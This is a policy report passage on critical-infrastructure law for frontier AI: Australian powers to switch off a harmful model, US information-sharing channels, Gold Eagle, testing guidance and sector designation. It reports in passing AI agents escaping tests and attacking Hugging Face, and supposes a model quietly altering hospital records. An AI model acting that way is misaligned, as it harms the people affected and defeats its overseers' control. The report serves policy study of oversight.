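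The directors argue convincingly that adding AI would not make a confusing law easier to follow, and that many AI companies are not important enough to need emergency rules. But the current test also creates confusion, because a data centre's duties depend on who its customers are and what data they hold, which the data centre may not know.

The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a consultation paper published in July, proposes replacing that test with a size threshold for shared data centres, with one megawatt of computing equipment as the starting point for discussion. Large commercial sites typically have between 15 and well over 100 megawatts, so most would qualify. The Sydney campus would probably qualify too if NEXTDC provided the site and OpenAI used it.

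A developer that trained models in its own building might still fall outside the rules, because the proposed size test excludes systems a company uses only for its own purposes. A separate test would cover large cloud and hosting services. It is unclear whether selling access to a model would count, since the department wants to exclude ordinary software licensing.

The proposals also fall well short of Good Ancestors' second recommendation. A data centre's risk management programme covers hazards to the data centre, such as a power failure or the theft of a model's weights, and would not require anyone to test whether the model was dangerous. Consultation closed on 31 July 2026, and the proposals would need an act of Parliament to take effect.

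### Could the Minister have a harmful model switched off?

Parliament wrote the Act mainly to keep important services running, but the government might want to shut down a harmful model. The wording of an action direction is broad enough to cover this, because it can require a company to stop doing "a specified act or thing". The Act also counts a computer program as an asset. Whether the Minister could give such an order depends mostly on what the model had harmed.

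Suppose a model in a Sydney data centre starts breaking into banks' payment systems, and the data centre's operator refuses to shut it down. The Minister could probably order the operator to stop running the model, even though the data centre is working normally, because the banks are critical assets and the threat to the economy could be serious.

If the model gave many people dangerous medical advice or helped someone build a weapon, people could die without any critical asset failing. Part 3A would not apply unless the harm affected, or was about to affect, such an asset, for instance because hospitals had too many patients to function. Declaring a national emergency would not remove that condition.

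ASD's power to delete a program or disconnect a computer is narrower still, because it applies only when there is a cyber security incident. The current definition requires someone to access, change or impair a computer without authority. It is unclear whether this covers a model that starts deleting accounts on systems a bank has allowed it to use.

The Department of Home Affairs has proposed to settle this by extending the definition to authorised AI systems that are "compromised, manipulated or materially uncontrolled" and cause cyber-related harm. Part 3A uses the same definition, so the change could let ASD remove a model that is out of control if the other conditions were met. The department would exclude ordinary model errors. That is sensible for minor faults, but early in an emergency it may be very hard to tell an error from a loss of control.

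Section 32 of the Act also lets the Minister direct companies when there is a risk "prejudicial to security". The Minister must first have an adverse security assessment of the company and try to negotiate in good faith. The company normally has at least 28 days to comment, though the Minister can shorten that period in an urgent case. "Security" has the same meaning here as in the law on Australia's domestic intelligence agency, which covers threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, so the power might not cover damage done by a model without a hostile person behind it. The Department of Home Affairs received 50 submissions on changes to this power in 2026.

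Even a valid order might not stop the harm. Hospitals and banks could depend on the same model, so the Minister would have to weigh the damage from switching it off. The developer might also run copies in other countries, so if an order stopped the model at a Sydney data centre, Australians might still be able to reach it on a server in the United States.

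## How do AI developers work with the US government without a sector of their own?

Frontier AI developers already work with the federal government through the information technology sector, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, a clearinghouse for software flaws and several other channels. All of these channels are voluntary. Most exist to deal with hackers, so they would help much more if someone attacked an AI company than if one of its models began causing harm without an attacker.

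| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Could it act within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology sector coordinating council | Technology companies and trade associations, which advise CISA | Joint advice on plans and policy | It could hold an urgent call, but it mainly plans ahead |
| IT-ISAC, the same sector's information sharing centre | Technology companies | Warnings about attacks, including those that use AI | Yes, to send a warning |
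| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA and companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Details of attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | In principle, but CISA has lost many staff |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six technology companies, without the government | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Perhaps, among its members |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | Government scientists and developers that sign agreements | Access to models, and test results | Sometimes, to get a flaw fixed |
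| Pre-release framework under Executive Order 14409 | Security agencies and developers that volunteer | Access to models with advanced hacking skills | No, it is for reviews of up to 30 days |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon, AI companies, software makers and infrastructure operators | Software flaws and their repairs | Unproven |

### A place in the information technology sector

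An AI developer can seek a seat on the information technology sector's coordinating council and join IT-ISAC. The two memberships are separate and voluntary. A council member can help advise CISA, the sector's lead agency. But the developer would share the council with hardware makers and internet companies, whose main concern is unlikely to be how AI models behave.

IT-ISAC handles day-to-day threats. Its technical committee and special interest groups often discuss AI, and it has dedicated forums for AI-related threats, according to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It also exchanges intelligence with other industries' ISACs. If hackers found a new way to steal a model's weights, the developer could warn IT-ISAC the same day, though nobody could force it to. The warning could then reach banks and hospitals through their own ISACs.

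Developers can also work with another industry's information-sharing centre. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC to explore how AI can help state and local governments and infrastructure organisations defend their networks.

### CISA's playbook and the staff behind it

In January 2025, the AI arm of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative produced a playbook for reporting AI security threats, with contributions from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Exclusive: Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025), the playbook has two checklists for sharing information, one of them for details of an ongoing attack. With a checklist, a company under attack does not have to work out what officials need to know. But the dangers Axios described, such as attackers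 poisoning a model or taking control of an autonomous agent, all begin with someone exploiting a security flaw.

The playbook also depends on CISA having people to act on the reports. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the staff who have left since then include experts in AI security. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

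When Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of AI-driven hacking in spring 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led the early calls with technology companies. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, took part, but sources told Axios that the agency had a secondary role. Developers could still reach senior officials quickly, but they could not assume that CISA would be in charge.

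### What developers tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats to those systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The agreement goes beyond ordinary cybersecurity because it covers sharing information about models' capabilities. A developer could use it to warn rivals that a new model was unexpectedly good at helping people make a biological weapon, even if no attack had occurred. But the government is not a party to the agreement, so officials would learn of the danger only if a member told them.

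AI developers' chief executives briefly had a formal way to advise DHS through its AI Safety and Security Board, which began in April 2024. Its members included the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, civil rights leaders and academics. The board advised on how to use AI safely in critical infrastructure and was not an emergency body. Kristi Noem ordered it closed in 2025, when she ended CIPAC.

### Giving government scientists access to models

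The Commerce Department's AI centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, its staff include experts in machine learning and cybersecurity, and Donald Trump's AI Action Plan made it responsible for working with developers to protect companies from AI security risks.

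Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and did not include every frontier developer.

Of these channels, this one gives officials the best chance to examine a model themselves. In 2025, OpenAI said the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But the centre is not a regulator, and the agreement would not let it order a repair if a developer disagreed about how serious a problem was.

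### The AI-ISAC

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. DHS would set it up with the Commerce centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director, to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across all the critical infrastructure sectors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an infrastructure sector.

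In February 2026, Andersen said that agencies were still exchanging a draft memo on how to create the centre and that he knew of no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quoted him as calling the memo "pre-decisional". Officials were still considering several options. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, but he also wanted a design good enough that the industry would not later feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". The centre does not appear to have opened by early December, more than 16 months after Trump proposed it.

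IT-ISAC thinks the government does not need to create an ISAC for AI. It argues that attackers use AI alongside many other tools, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or malicious software. An ISAC is useful partly because it looks at all the threats to its members together and tells them which matter most. Agencies with intelligence about AI-driven attacks can already send it to the existing centres, which know how their own industries work and can tailor the advice.

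IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members. But its argument is convincing for attacks in which criminals only use AI to do familiar things faster. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance made a similar point in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. He said it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing" when an AI tool does it, but that AI might also create threats that need a different response.

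The argument is weaker for flaws inside the models. If someone discovered a way to make several companies' models ignore their safety rules, a handful of developers would need to discuss it in detail, but most of IT-ISAC's members could do little about it. That is a reason to have a specialist group, though it could still be part of IT-ISAC, as the food industry's centre now is. This would probably be quicker than waiting for agencies to agree on the design of a new organisation.

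### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created two more ways for developers to work with the government. The first is a framework for showing officials powerful models before release, and the second is the clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle.

Under the order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to do three things:

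- ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies;
- give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before the model is widely available.

Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This help could address the complaint that large banks were able to test Mythos while small ones had to wait.

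The framework selects models only by their hacking skills, so it would miss many dangerous ones. A model could help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive its users, without being good enough at hacking to qualify. The Congressional Research Service also warned that developers might refuse to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards protecting AI from outside threats.

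The order does not authorise a licence requirement for new models. But the month Trump signed it, his administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline, citing security worries. It relented weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Agencies were not due to finish the voluntary framework until August, so it could not have handled the dispute. Other developers may now cooperate more readily because they know the government can act against them, or they may be slower to show officials what a new model can do.

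### How a flaw moves through Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle began work in July 2026. The Treasury runs it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Suppose an AI developer's model finds a serious flaw in open-source code that many hospitals use. The government has published few details, but the report should move roughly like this:

1. The developer submits it through VINCE, an online platform for reporting software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the platform, and CISA already used it before Gold Eagle.
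2. Automated tools, including AI, remove duplicate reports and help to identify the most urgent ones.
3. The most important reports go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which can privately contact the people who maintain the code.
4. Engineers from industry and government confirm the flaw and work on a repair.
5. Gold Eagle sends information about the repair to software companies, agencies and infrastructure operators. The hospitals, or their suppliers, still have to install it.

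Gold Eagle also searches for flaws itself. A White House official said the search would use models such as Mythos. Officials hope to coordinate these searches so that different organisations do not waste time on the same flaw.

It is not meant for reporting attacks in progress. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies should still report those through the existing incident channels. A developer whose model was damaging a hospital's records would therefore need to use those channels.

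### Has it worked?

At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already started receiving and prioritising reports, but gave no numbers. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which AI developers would take part, how long participants would keep a flaw secret, and whether anyone would commit to installing the repairs. The government does not appear to have published figures since then on how many flaws Gold Eagle has found or helped to fix.

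Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that security experts doubted much of the clearinghouse plan. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months, a serious delay when attackers can now use AI to exploit a new flaw within minutes. The Congressional Research Service said the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

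Alex Stamos of the AI security company Corridor thought that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. IBM and the Linux Foundation, among others, have started their own projects to find and repair flaws. Large banks were early users of Mythos, which helps explain why the Treasury is in charge. But Moussouris said the Treasury lacked the relationships with security researchers that CISA and the CERT Coordination Center had built. She also warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for hackers.

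The best argument for Gold Eagle is that infrastructure companies need someone to tell them which of thousands of repairs matter most. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought this was an important job for government. Agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, while a software company usually does not. A small water utility would benefit most, since it cannot search its own systems with a frontier model. But the water sector's experience suggests that it may also lack the staff to install the repairs.

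Companies may be reluctant to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that the government had given little detail about how it would protect them, especially when a flaw had no fix yet. The 2015 information-sharing law offers some protection, and a White House official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law lapse.

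### A White House task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Sector councils normally hear a narrower range of opinion.

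The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. It commissioned a report from the President's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last could include models that cause harm without an attacker, a risk the older channels mostly neglect.

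At a meeting on 12 November, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The need for these standards was already clear. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI and other developers disclosed more cases of AI agents escaping from tests, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. The companies could have told the government sooner through several existing channels, but none required them to.

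CISA was "nowhere to be seen" at the task force's public launch (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Four weeks later it was still absent from public discussion of the group, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may be advising in private, but if it is not, the task force will lack the agency that runs ANCHOR-CI and knows whom to call in most sectors.

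In late November the White House was reorganising how it handles cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). A developer that had relied on contacts there since the Mythos calls might have to find new ones.

### Guidance on testing, October 2026

CISA helped write the government's main response to the summer's escapes. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and the Commerce centre in publishing voluntary guidance on how developers should secure the environments where they test AI agents. The agencies recommended stronger technical controls, independent testing and clear policies on when to shut down a model or test. They also wanted outside auditors to check developers' controls, and senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, according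 to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

In one recommendation, the agencies cautioned developers against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the models they were testing. Chris Painter, president of the independent evaluator METR, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies did almost exactly this because their tests produced too much data for people to read.

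Unlike most of these arrangements, the guidance directly addresses what a developer's own model might do. But it is voluntary, and it deals with models during testing. A company could follow all of it and still have no agreed procedure for a model that millions of people were already using.

### Three bad mornings at an AI company

Suppose an AI developer discovers that hackers have stolen an employee's password and are copying its model. The developer can call the FBI and CISA, use the 2025 checklist, and warn other companies through IT-ISAC. CISA may be short of staff, but the developer knows what to report, and the 2015 law should protect much of what it shares.

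If Juniper's model finds a dangerous flaw in software that runs power stations, Juniper can contact the software's maker or report the flaw through Gold Eagle. The report might move slowly, but someone is responsible for handling it.

Then suppose Juniper learns that its latest model, which hospitals use to manage patient records, has been quietly changing some of those records. No hacker is involved, and no one else's software is at fault. Juniper could tell the Commerce centre, which may have tested the model, or phone an official it knows at the White House. Either might respond quickly, but neither has a published procedure for warning every affected hospital and deciding whether the model should stay online. It is also uncertain whether the 2015 law would protect the information Juniper shares with them or with its rivals.

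Juniper would also have a commercial reason to investigate for a few days before telling anyone. The task force's reporting standards could remove the option to wait if they are binding and apply to models already in use. As of mid-November, officials had reported progress on the standards but not their completion.

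## How does an industry become a sector, and what changes when it does?

Presidents control the list of critical infrastructure sectors, and the Department of Homeland Security (2021) counted at least twelve revisions to it between 1996 and 2017. A vital industry is not added automatically. If it is added, it gains a lead agency and better access to officials, but the government gets almost no new power over its companies.

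### Who can designate a sector

| How it happens | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | The President | In 2013, PPD-21 made postal services a subsector of transportation |
| Decision under an existing directive | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Critical manufacturing became a sector in 2008, and election infrastructure a subsector in 2017 |
| National infrastructure plan | DHS | The 2006 plan made schools a subsector |
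| Review under the 2021 defence authorisation act | The President, after the Secretary makes a recommendation | None so far |

Congress could also create a sector by statute, but it has left the list to the executive branch. Section 9002 of the 2021 act sets out a procedure for revising the list, and that procedure appears in the U.S. Code under *Sector Risk Management Agencies*. At least once every five years, the Secretary must evaluate the sectors and the agencies that lead them, then recommend any changes. The President has 180 days to decide and must explain the decision to Congress. The government must publish any new designation in the Federal Register.

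A President can probably still change the list without waiting for a recommendation, since the list is in a presidential memorandum. It is less clear whether a Secretary could still add a sector alone, as in 2008, because under the 2021 act the Secretary recommends changes and the President makes them.

The first review was slow. DHS had until mid-2021 to finish its report but dated it 12 November. The White House took another year to send it to Congress, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Biden administration left space vulnerable to cyberattack*. Joe Biden did not settle the list of sectors until he issued NSM-22 in April 2024. The next evaluation is due by the end of 2026, whether the five-year interval runs from the act or from the first report. It is unclear whether DHS has started it.

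### The four criteria

CISA wrote the 2021 report for DHS and proposed a way to judge candidates. An industry should become a sector if it meets four criteria:

1. Its facilities and systems belong together and serve a shared purpose that the public, businesses or the government rely on.
2. Disrupting it could have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules, policies and organisations do not fully manage its risks.
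4. The companies and agencies involved would clearly benefit from a formal partnership, beyond any cooperation they already have.

CISA turned these criteria into five yes-or-no questions by splitting the first in two. If every answer is yes, officials should recommend designation. But CISA warned against treating the questions as "a fixed algorithm", and it set no threshold for how much damage counts as debilitating, so two agencies could look at the same facts and disagree.

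Under the last two criteria, an industry can be vital to the country and still not need a sector if regulators already manage its risks or its companies already work together well. CISA had reason to be selective because the United States already had far more sectors than the average country in a 2018 OECD survey, and CISA thought that too many could fragment the government's work.

### Election systems, 2017

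Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector on 6 January 2017, two weeks before Barack Obama left office. A few hours earlier, US intelligence agencies had released a report accusing Russian leaders of interfering in the 2016 election.

Johnson made the designation in a memorandum to one of the department's under secretaries. In a draft released two years later, *Designation of Election Infrastructure as a Subsector* (Johnson, 2019), the stated aim was for elections to remain a priority "on a more formal and enduring basis". Johnson publicly promised priority for cybersecurity help in *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (Johnson, 2017).

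CISA had not yet written its criteria, but elections would have met most of them. Voter rolls, voting machines and counting systems clearly serve a common function, and a serious failure could leave the country without an accepted winner. Thousands of state and local offices managed the risks separately, and few could track foreign hackers on their own. The benefit of a formal partnership was less clear, because many of the officials who would have to join did not want one.

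PBS reported that many states had opposed the move because they feared a larger federal role. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, called the move "legally and historically unprecedented" (NASS, 2017). A member of the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections, objected to its "vast" scope, which included storage sites on private property (McCormick, 2017).

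Some state officials were less hostile. In *Secretary Padilla Responds to DHS Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2017), California Secretary of State Alex Padilla welcomed partnerships on election security but said the designation raised important questions.

DHS assured the states that they would keep full responsibility for running elections, according to eWeek's *DHS Adds Elections Machines, Systems to Critical Infrastructure List*. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Johnson denied the designation was a federal takeover and said it would let officials have "full and frank discussions" with the people responsible for elections.

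The designation gave DHS no authority to change how a state registered voters or counted votes, and it did not lead to a federal takeover of elections. State and local officials held most of the seats on the election subsector's government council when it formed in October 2017. Election companies set up their own council a few months later, and election offices got an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) in 2018.

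The promise of lasting priority proved less reliable. In early 2025 the Trump administration stopped funding the election ISAC, even though elections were still a subsector.

### Space systems, left out in 2024

Space was a stronger candidate for sector status than many industries that already had it. Banks, power grids and phone networks rely on timing signals from GPS satellites, and the armed forces use satellites for communication and navigation.

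CISA described an "opportunity" to create a space sector, depending on a further review, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022). Some later accounts wrongly say that CISA recommended creating one.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, which continues the work of a commission Congress set up to write a national cyber strategy, made the case for designation in *Time to Designate Space Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (Cilluffo, Montgomery and colleagues, 2023). In an opinion article with the same title, Montgomery pointed out that China was getting better at striking satellites with cyber operations and electronic warfare, and that Russia had already hacked American satellite communications networks. He also wanted Congress, NASA and other agencies to lead the work, because designation alone would not be enough.

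Officials were unconvinced. When someone at a satellite industry event asked Chris Inglis, then National Cyber Director, whether space would become the seventeenth sector, he replied, "I don't think so," and said the administration would protect space systems in another way (README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin*). After Biden signed NSM-22, officials said they had left space out because its infrastructure was widely segmented (Poremba, 2024).

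This reason is weaker than it first appears, because the transportation sector includes airlines, railways, ports and pipelines, which are at least as different from one another as satellites are from ground stations. Officials could have made a better argument from the other criteria. Satellite companies already had an ISAC, and some of their services fell under communications or defence, so it was less obvious what a new sector would add.

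The Cipher Brief's article blames the process, arguing that the Federal Senior Leadership Council, a group of agencies that advises on the sectors, worked by consensus and could not agree on anything bold. That is plausible, because an agency that might lose responsibilities to a new sector could refuse to agree to it. CISA's report had recommended that the council decide by consensus.

Before the memorandum came out, Montgomery warned that omitting space would produce "an insufficient document", CyberScoop reported. A week after Biden signed it, National Cyber Director Harry Coker distanced himself from the decision to leave space out. His office was already working on minimum security requirements for the government's own space systems (Friedman, 2024, *NCD Coker previews upcoming minimum security requirements for government space systems*). The government can set such requirements for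 systems it owns without creating a sector, but they would not apply to a private satellite that no agency used.

### The bioeconomy

The bioeconomy is the part of the economy that uses living things or biological processes to make products such as medicines, crops and fuels. CISA suggested evaluating it alongside space, and Biden left it out too. Officials do not appear to have given a separate reason.

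The bioeconomy would have had more trouble than the space industry in showing that it was a coherent sector. A vaccine factory already belongs to the healthcare sector, a seed company to food and agriculture, and many industrial biotechnology plants to chemicals. A new sector could have helped these companies discuss shared threats, such as the theft of genetic data. But each company might then have had two lead agencies and two councils, and it would have been hard to decide where the sector ended.

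### What changes

| Effect | Does designation bring it? |
|---|---|
| A federal agency that leads work with the industry | Yes |
| A council of companies and a matching council of agencies | Usually, but companies can decline to join |
| Priority for federal help and intelligence | In principle, but with no guaranteed money or staff |
| A duty to report cyber incidents | Possibly, under a 2022 law |
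| A licence requirement | No |
| Binding safety or security standards | No |
| A government power to order a shutdown | No |

Gaining a lead agency is probably the most useful change. An industry that isn't a sector can talk to any willing agency, but no agency has a general duty to look after it. A sector's lead agency, called its sector risk management agency, must by law assess the industry's risks, recommend security measures, help companies share information, and support companies during an incident.

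Choosing that agency can be difficult. DHS regards regulatory authority as a central reason for giving an agency the job, but a new industry may have no regulator. DHS has often taken the job itself. It led or jointly led 36% of the sectors in 2002 and 63% in 2013. Another new sector might therefore go to CISA, which has lost many of the staff who would support it.

The promised help is harder to measure. Derek Johnson reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) that designation would open up a range of federal services, tools and resources. But an industry can keep its status and lose the funding, as happened with the election ISAC. Designation also does not put every company in a sector on the government's secret list of the most important organisations. The existing version of that list had only about 500 entries in 2024, according to Nextgov's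 *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024).

Sector membership can have unplanned consequences under other laws. California's 2020 stay-at-home order, for example, exempted workers in all sixteen sectors.

### The incident-reporting law

Congress attached a more deliberate consequence to sector membership when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Companies covered by the law will have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

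These duties have not started yet. CISA proposed the necessary rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies.

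The final text is not public, so it is unclear how far CISA agreed to companies' requests to narrow the rule. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* listed the range of companies covered among the issues still worth raising with the White House. It also noted that White House reviews of this kind have often taken only a few weeks.

Even then, the reporting law might not cover a company in a new sector. The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) covers a company only if it belongs to a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21" (PPD-21) and meets further conditions in CISA's rule. JD Supra explained that NSM-22 has since replaced PPD-21. In section 9002, by contrast, Congress referred to PPD-21 and "any successor or related document". A company in a seventeenth sector could therefore argue that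 Congress had tied the reporting law to the original sixteen.

CISA could answer that the company also belongs to one of the older sectors. A satellite operator might fall under communications, and an AI developer under information technology. So large AI developers may have to report serious cyber incidents whether or not they get their own sector. If a model gives dangerous advice while every computer involved works normally, the law is unlikely to help, because that would probably not count as a cyber incident.

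### What does not change

If the President made space systems a sector, a satellite operator would need the same licences as before. The sector's lead agency could brief the operator on Russian hackers and recommend encrypting the signals that control its satellites. But it could not require encryption unless another law already gave it that power.

The existing sectors work the same way. Officials' powers over reactor operators and electricity companies come from separate laws, and the chemical industry remained a sector after its mandatory security inspections ended in 2023. In the 2021 report, DHS acknowledged that purely voluntary approaches have "inherent limitations".

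People who want an AI sector accept that designation alone would not be enough. In *The Invisible Backbone*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks the President to designate AI and separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements. ARI expects designation to help the government develop security standards for AI. That could well happen, since a lead agency and a council would be natural places to write them, but companies could ignore the standards unless another law made them binding.

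### Data centres in the United Kingdom

The British government added data centres to its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The United States later turned down data centres, among other candidate sectors.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats and coordinate help in an emergency. Data centres would also get priority access to security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. An American industry gets much the same benefits when it becomes a sector.

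The British designation has similar limits too. It did not impose security rules on data centres, so the government introduced a separate bill in November 2025 to place binding duties on the larger ones. Data centres were easier to define than AI would be, because officials can identify the buildings and the companies that run them. The designation is meant to keep data centres working, including those that run AI models, but it gives officials no way to deal with a harmful model running in one of them.

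## Should frontier AI be a sector, or would a lighter arrangement do?

Frontier AI has a reasonable claim to become the seventeenth sector. But designation would mainly give the industry a lead agency and a council, and the government could provide much of that sooner through existing arrangements. Whether to designate it also depends on whether the sector would contain only the few companies that train the most capable models or the whole industry that supplies and runs them.

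### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov made the fullest case for a sector in their August 2026 paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They argue that AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their own systems, but no single company can protect the industry from a hostile state. The sector they propose has four parts, all of which overlap with existing sectors.

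| Part of the AI sector | What it includes | Closest existing sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Design, training, testing and model weights | Information technology |
| Computing | Data centres and other equipment that runs AI | Information technology; communications |
| Hardware | Chip design, chip factories and their suppliers | Information technology; critical manufacturing |
| Delivery | Platforms through which customers use the models | Information technology |

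The sector would also include some infrastructure that now belongs to other sectors, such as the fibre links between AI data centres and the generators on their sites.

ARI wants the President to create the sector in a national security memorandum, which would:

- appoint a sector risk management agency (SRMA) for AI, to develop security standards with companies and other agencies;
- add AI to the national plan for reducing infrastructure risks;
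- identify the AI organisations whose failure would do the most damage, so that they get help first;
- tell intelligence agencies to assess threats to the industry and share what they can with companies;
- let the lead agency coordinate existing powers and funding, including the Defense Production Act, to protect supplies and speed up construction.

CISA and NIST would also classify AI systems by how advanced they are, where people use them and how much harm they could do. The government would use these classifications to decide which organisations belong to the sector.

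ARI says designating frontier AI as a sector would require AI companies to report serious cyber incidents under the 2022 reporting law, but it is unclear whether that law would cover a seventeenth sector.

The paper doesn't name a lead agency. Maksimov told CyberScoop's Derek Johnson that CISA made the most sense because it already leads eight sectors and is used to problems that cross industries.

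Most of ARI's proposal is about protecting AI from attackers who might poison a model's training data, steal its weights or cut off the supply of chips. ARI also wants developers to make their models safe and reliable, but its memorandum has no procedure for dealing with a model that causes harm without an attacker.

### What developers and other industries want

In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a different main institution, the Commerce Department's AI centre (then called CAISI), to lead the government's work on frontier AI safety. The centre would have to test the most capable models, but OpenAI said its role was "not to approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

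Mandatory testing would go further than anything a sector designation provides. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a developer could release its model if the centre missed a deadline. The testing requirement would therefore have little effect unless the centre had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* in October, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The paper asked governments to require developers, the services that run models, and the businesses and people who use them to secure the systems they control. Such binding rules would need legislation whether or not AI became a sector.

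Other companies have mostly asked the government to improve existing arrangements. Google's *AI and the future of national security* recommends building on current cooperation and sharing good practice through industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. The forum takes the same view in *The AI Security Landscape*.

Industries that use AI want closer contact with its developers. In May, trade groups for community banks, healthcare companies, chemical distributors and others asked for regular joint testing and information sharing between frontier developers and infrastructure operators, according to Salivio (2026), in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*. They wanted agencies to update existing channels for this and to keep developers' safety practices voluntary.

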